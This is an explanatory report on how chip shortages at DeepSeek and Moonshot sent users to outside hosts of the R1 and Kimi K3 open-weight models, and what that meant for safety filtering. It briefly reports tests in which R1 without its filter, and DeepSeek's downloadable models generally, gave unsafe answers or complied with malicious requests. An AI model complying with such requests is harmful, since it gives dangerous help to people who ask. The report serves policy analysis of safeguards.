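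Copying DeepSeek's system would be expensive for a small host. A host that runs only R1 would need at least nine more H100s just to load V3 for reviewing, and it would have to compile its own keyword list. An 8B guard model that fits on one chip is more realistic, and after September 2025 a host could download Qwen3Guard for free.

In China, the law affects filtering by other hosts more than DeepSeek's advice does. Yuanbao and Baidu's search engine serve the public in mainland China, so they have the same duty to screen prompts as DeepSeek's own app. Huawei Cloud has a stop code for filtered output, which suggests that it screens developers' traffic too. A Chinese user who left the busy DeepSeek app for Yuanbao therefore moved from one filtered service to another, though the two companies may have set their filters differently.

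Business customers have less protection, because the Interim Measures exempt companies that use a model only for internal work. Tencent advertised one-click deployment. Both Sixth Tone and Chen and Zheng describe the launches in terms of price, speed and convenience, without mentioning safety filters.

An American host that serves foreigners is outside these rules. It may choose to run misuse filters because of its reputation or its contracts.

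Losing the lab's safety filters matters more for dangerous requests than for political ones. In DeepSeek's own tests, its risk control system cut the share of R1's answers to risky questions that were unsafe from 25.2% to 8.5%. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek's downloadable models in 2025 and found them much more likely than leading American models to comply with malicious requests.

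To see how rationing and outside hosting combine, suppose users have 100 risky questions and DeepSeek has the capacity to answer 60 of them.

| What happens | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek answers all 100 with its filter | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek answers 60 with its filter, and 40 get no answer | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek answers 60 with its filter, and an unfiltered host answers 40 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek answers 60 without its filter, and 40 get no answer | 15.1 |

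In this example, sending 40% of the questions to an unfiltered host does as much harm as removing DeepSeek's filter. If the outside host's filter were as good as DeepSeek's, the third row would fall back to 8.5. The example assumes that the people who leave ask the same questions as those who stay. In practice, someone determined to get dangerous help could use an unfiltered copy whether or not DeepSeek was busy. The shortage mainly moves ordinary users to other hosts, and these users ask few dangerous questions but may not know that the filter is gone.

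### Kimi K3 in July 2026

R1's weights were public from the day of its release, so other hosts could take the overflow at once. But Moonshot didn't release K3's weights until 27 July, eight days after it paused new subscriptions. Until then, people who couldn't subscribe had no independently hosted copy of K3 to use.

Moonshot had promised Kimi K3's weights when it launched the model (The Indian Express, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*), so the release was not a response to the shortage. But the shortage made the release more useful to the company. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, argues that open weights make available computing capacity that other companies have already paid for (quoted in Krywko, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*).

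Few organisations can run K3, because its weights would fill at least 18 H100s even in the compact format described in Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. In the days around the release, Digital Trends expected cloud providers and large companies to be the first to offer it at scale, and Chan named Databricks, an American data company, as a likely host. The licence mentions certified inference partners, but The Indian Express does not name any.

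K3's licence gives Moonshot more control over hosts than DeepSeek has over R1's:

- A company that sells access to language models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.
- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3".
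- Neither rule applies to purely internal use, or to K3 as served by Moonshot or its certified partners.

The terms that The Indian Express describes protect Moonshot's revenue and brand, but none requires a filter. Moonshot could still require one in its separate agreements with large hosts, which DeepSeek can't do under the MIT licence. That requirement wouldn't cover small hosts or companies that only relay requests to someone else's copy of the model.

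For hosts outside these agreements, only the safeguards built into the weights are certain to come with the model. Moonshot, for example, removed cyberattack material from the training data of the later K3.1 Pro. This safeguard works the same way on anyone's chips unless the host trains the material back in.

The hosts Chan had in mind also serve different customers from the people Moonshot turned away. Databricks sells tools to businesses, while would-be Kimi subscribers need a finished chatbot. People turned away from K3 may therefore have gone mostly to rival chatbots, which have their own models and filters.

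### How much of this a shortage causes

Labs with plenty of chips release open models too. The Economist itself gives the counter-example of Alibaba, which had large cloud infrastructure in 2025 and still published its Qwen models. By the middle of that year, developers had built more than 113,000 models on Qwen, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, which also describes how Alibaba fitted its models to its cloud and chip business. Open models bring Alibaba cloud customers, so it would have a reason to publish weights even if it never ran short of chips. OpenAI and Google also offer open models, though Krywko notes that they keep their most capable systems closed. Chan himself says that limited compute makes open release more attractive but doesn't fully explain it.

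Users also leave to get a lower price or to keep their data off a Chinese company's servers. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that R1 had been downloaded 10.9 million times by September 2025. Some of those downloads may be researchers' tests or automated copies, and the count doesn't separate people who left because of the queues from people who never used DeepSeek's service.

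Moves to a faster host are harder to classify, because slow answers can be a form of rationing. A developer who switched for speed may have been reacting to the shortage even if no request failed.

A better test would compare weekly token counts for R1 at DeepSeek and at each outside host with DeepSeek's outages and every host's prices. If outside use jumped when DeepSeek's service failed and fell back when the service recovered, the shortage would be the likely cause. A steady rise that followed the discounts would point to price. OpenRouter records this kind of data, but only for its own customers, so it misses people who opened Yuanbao instead.
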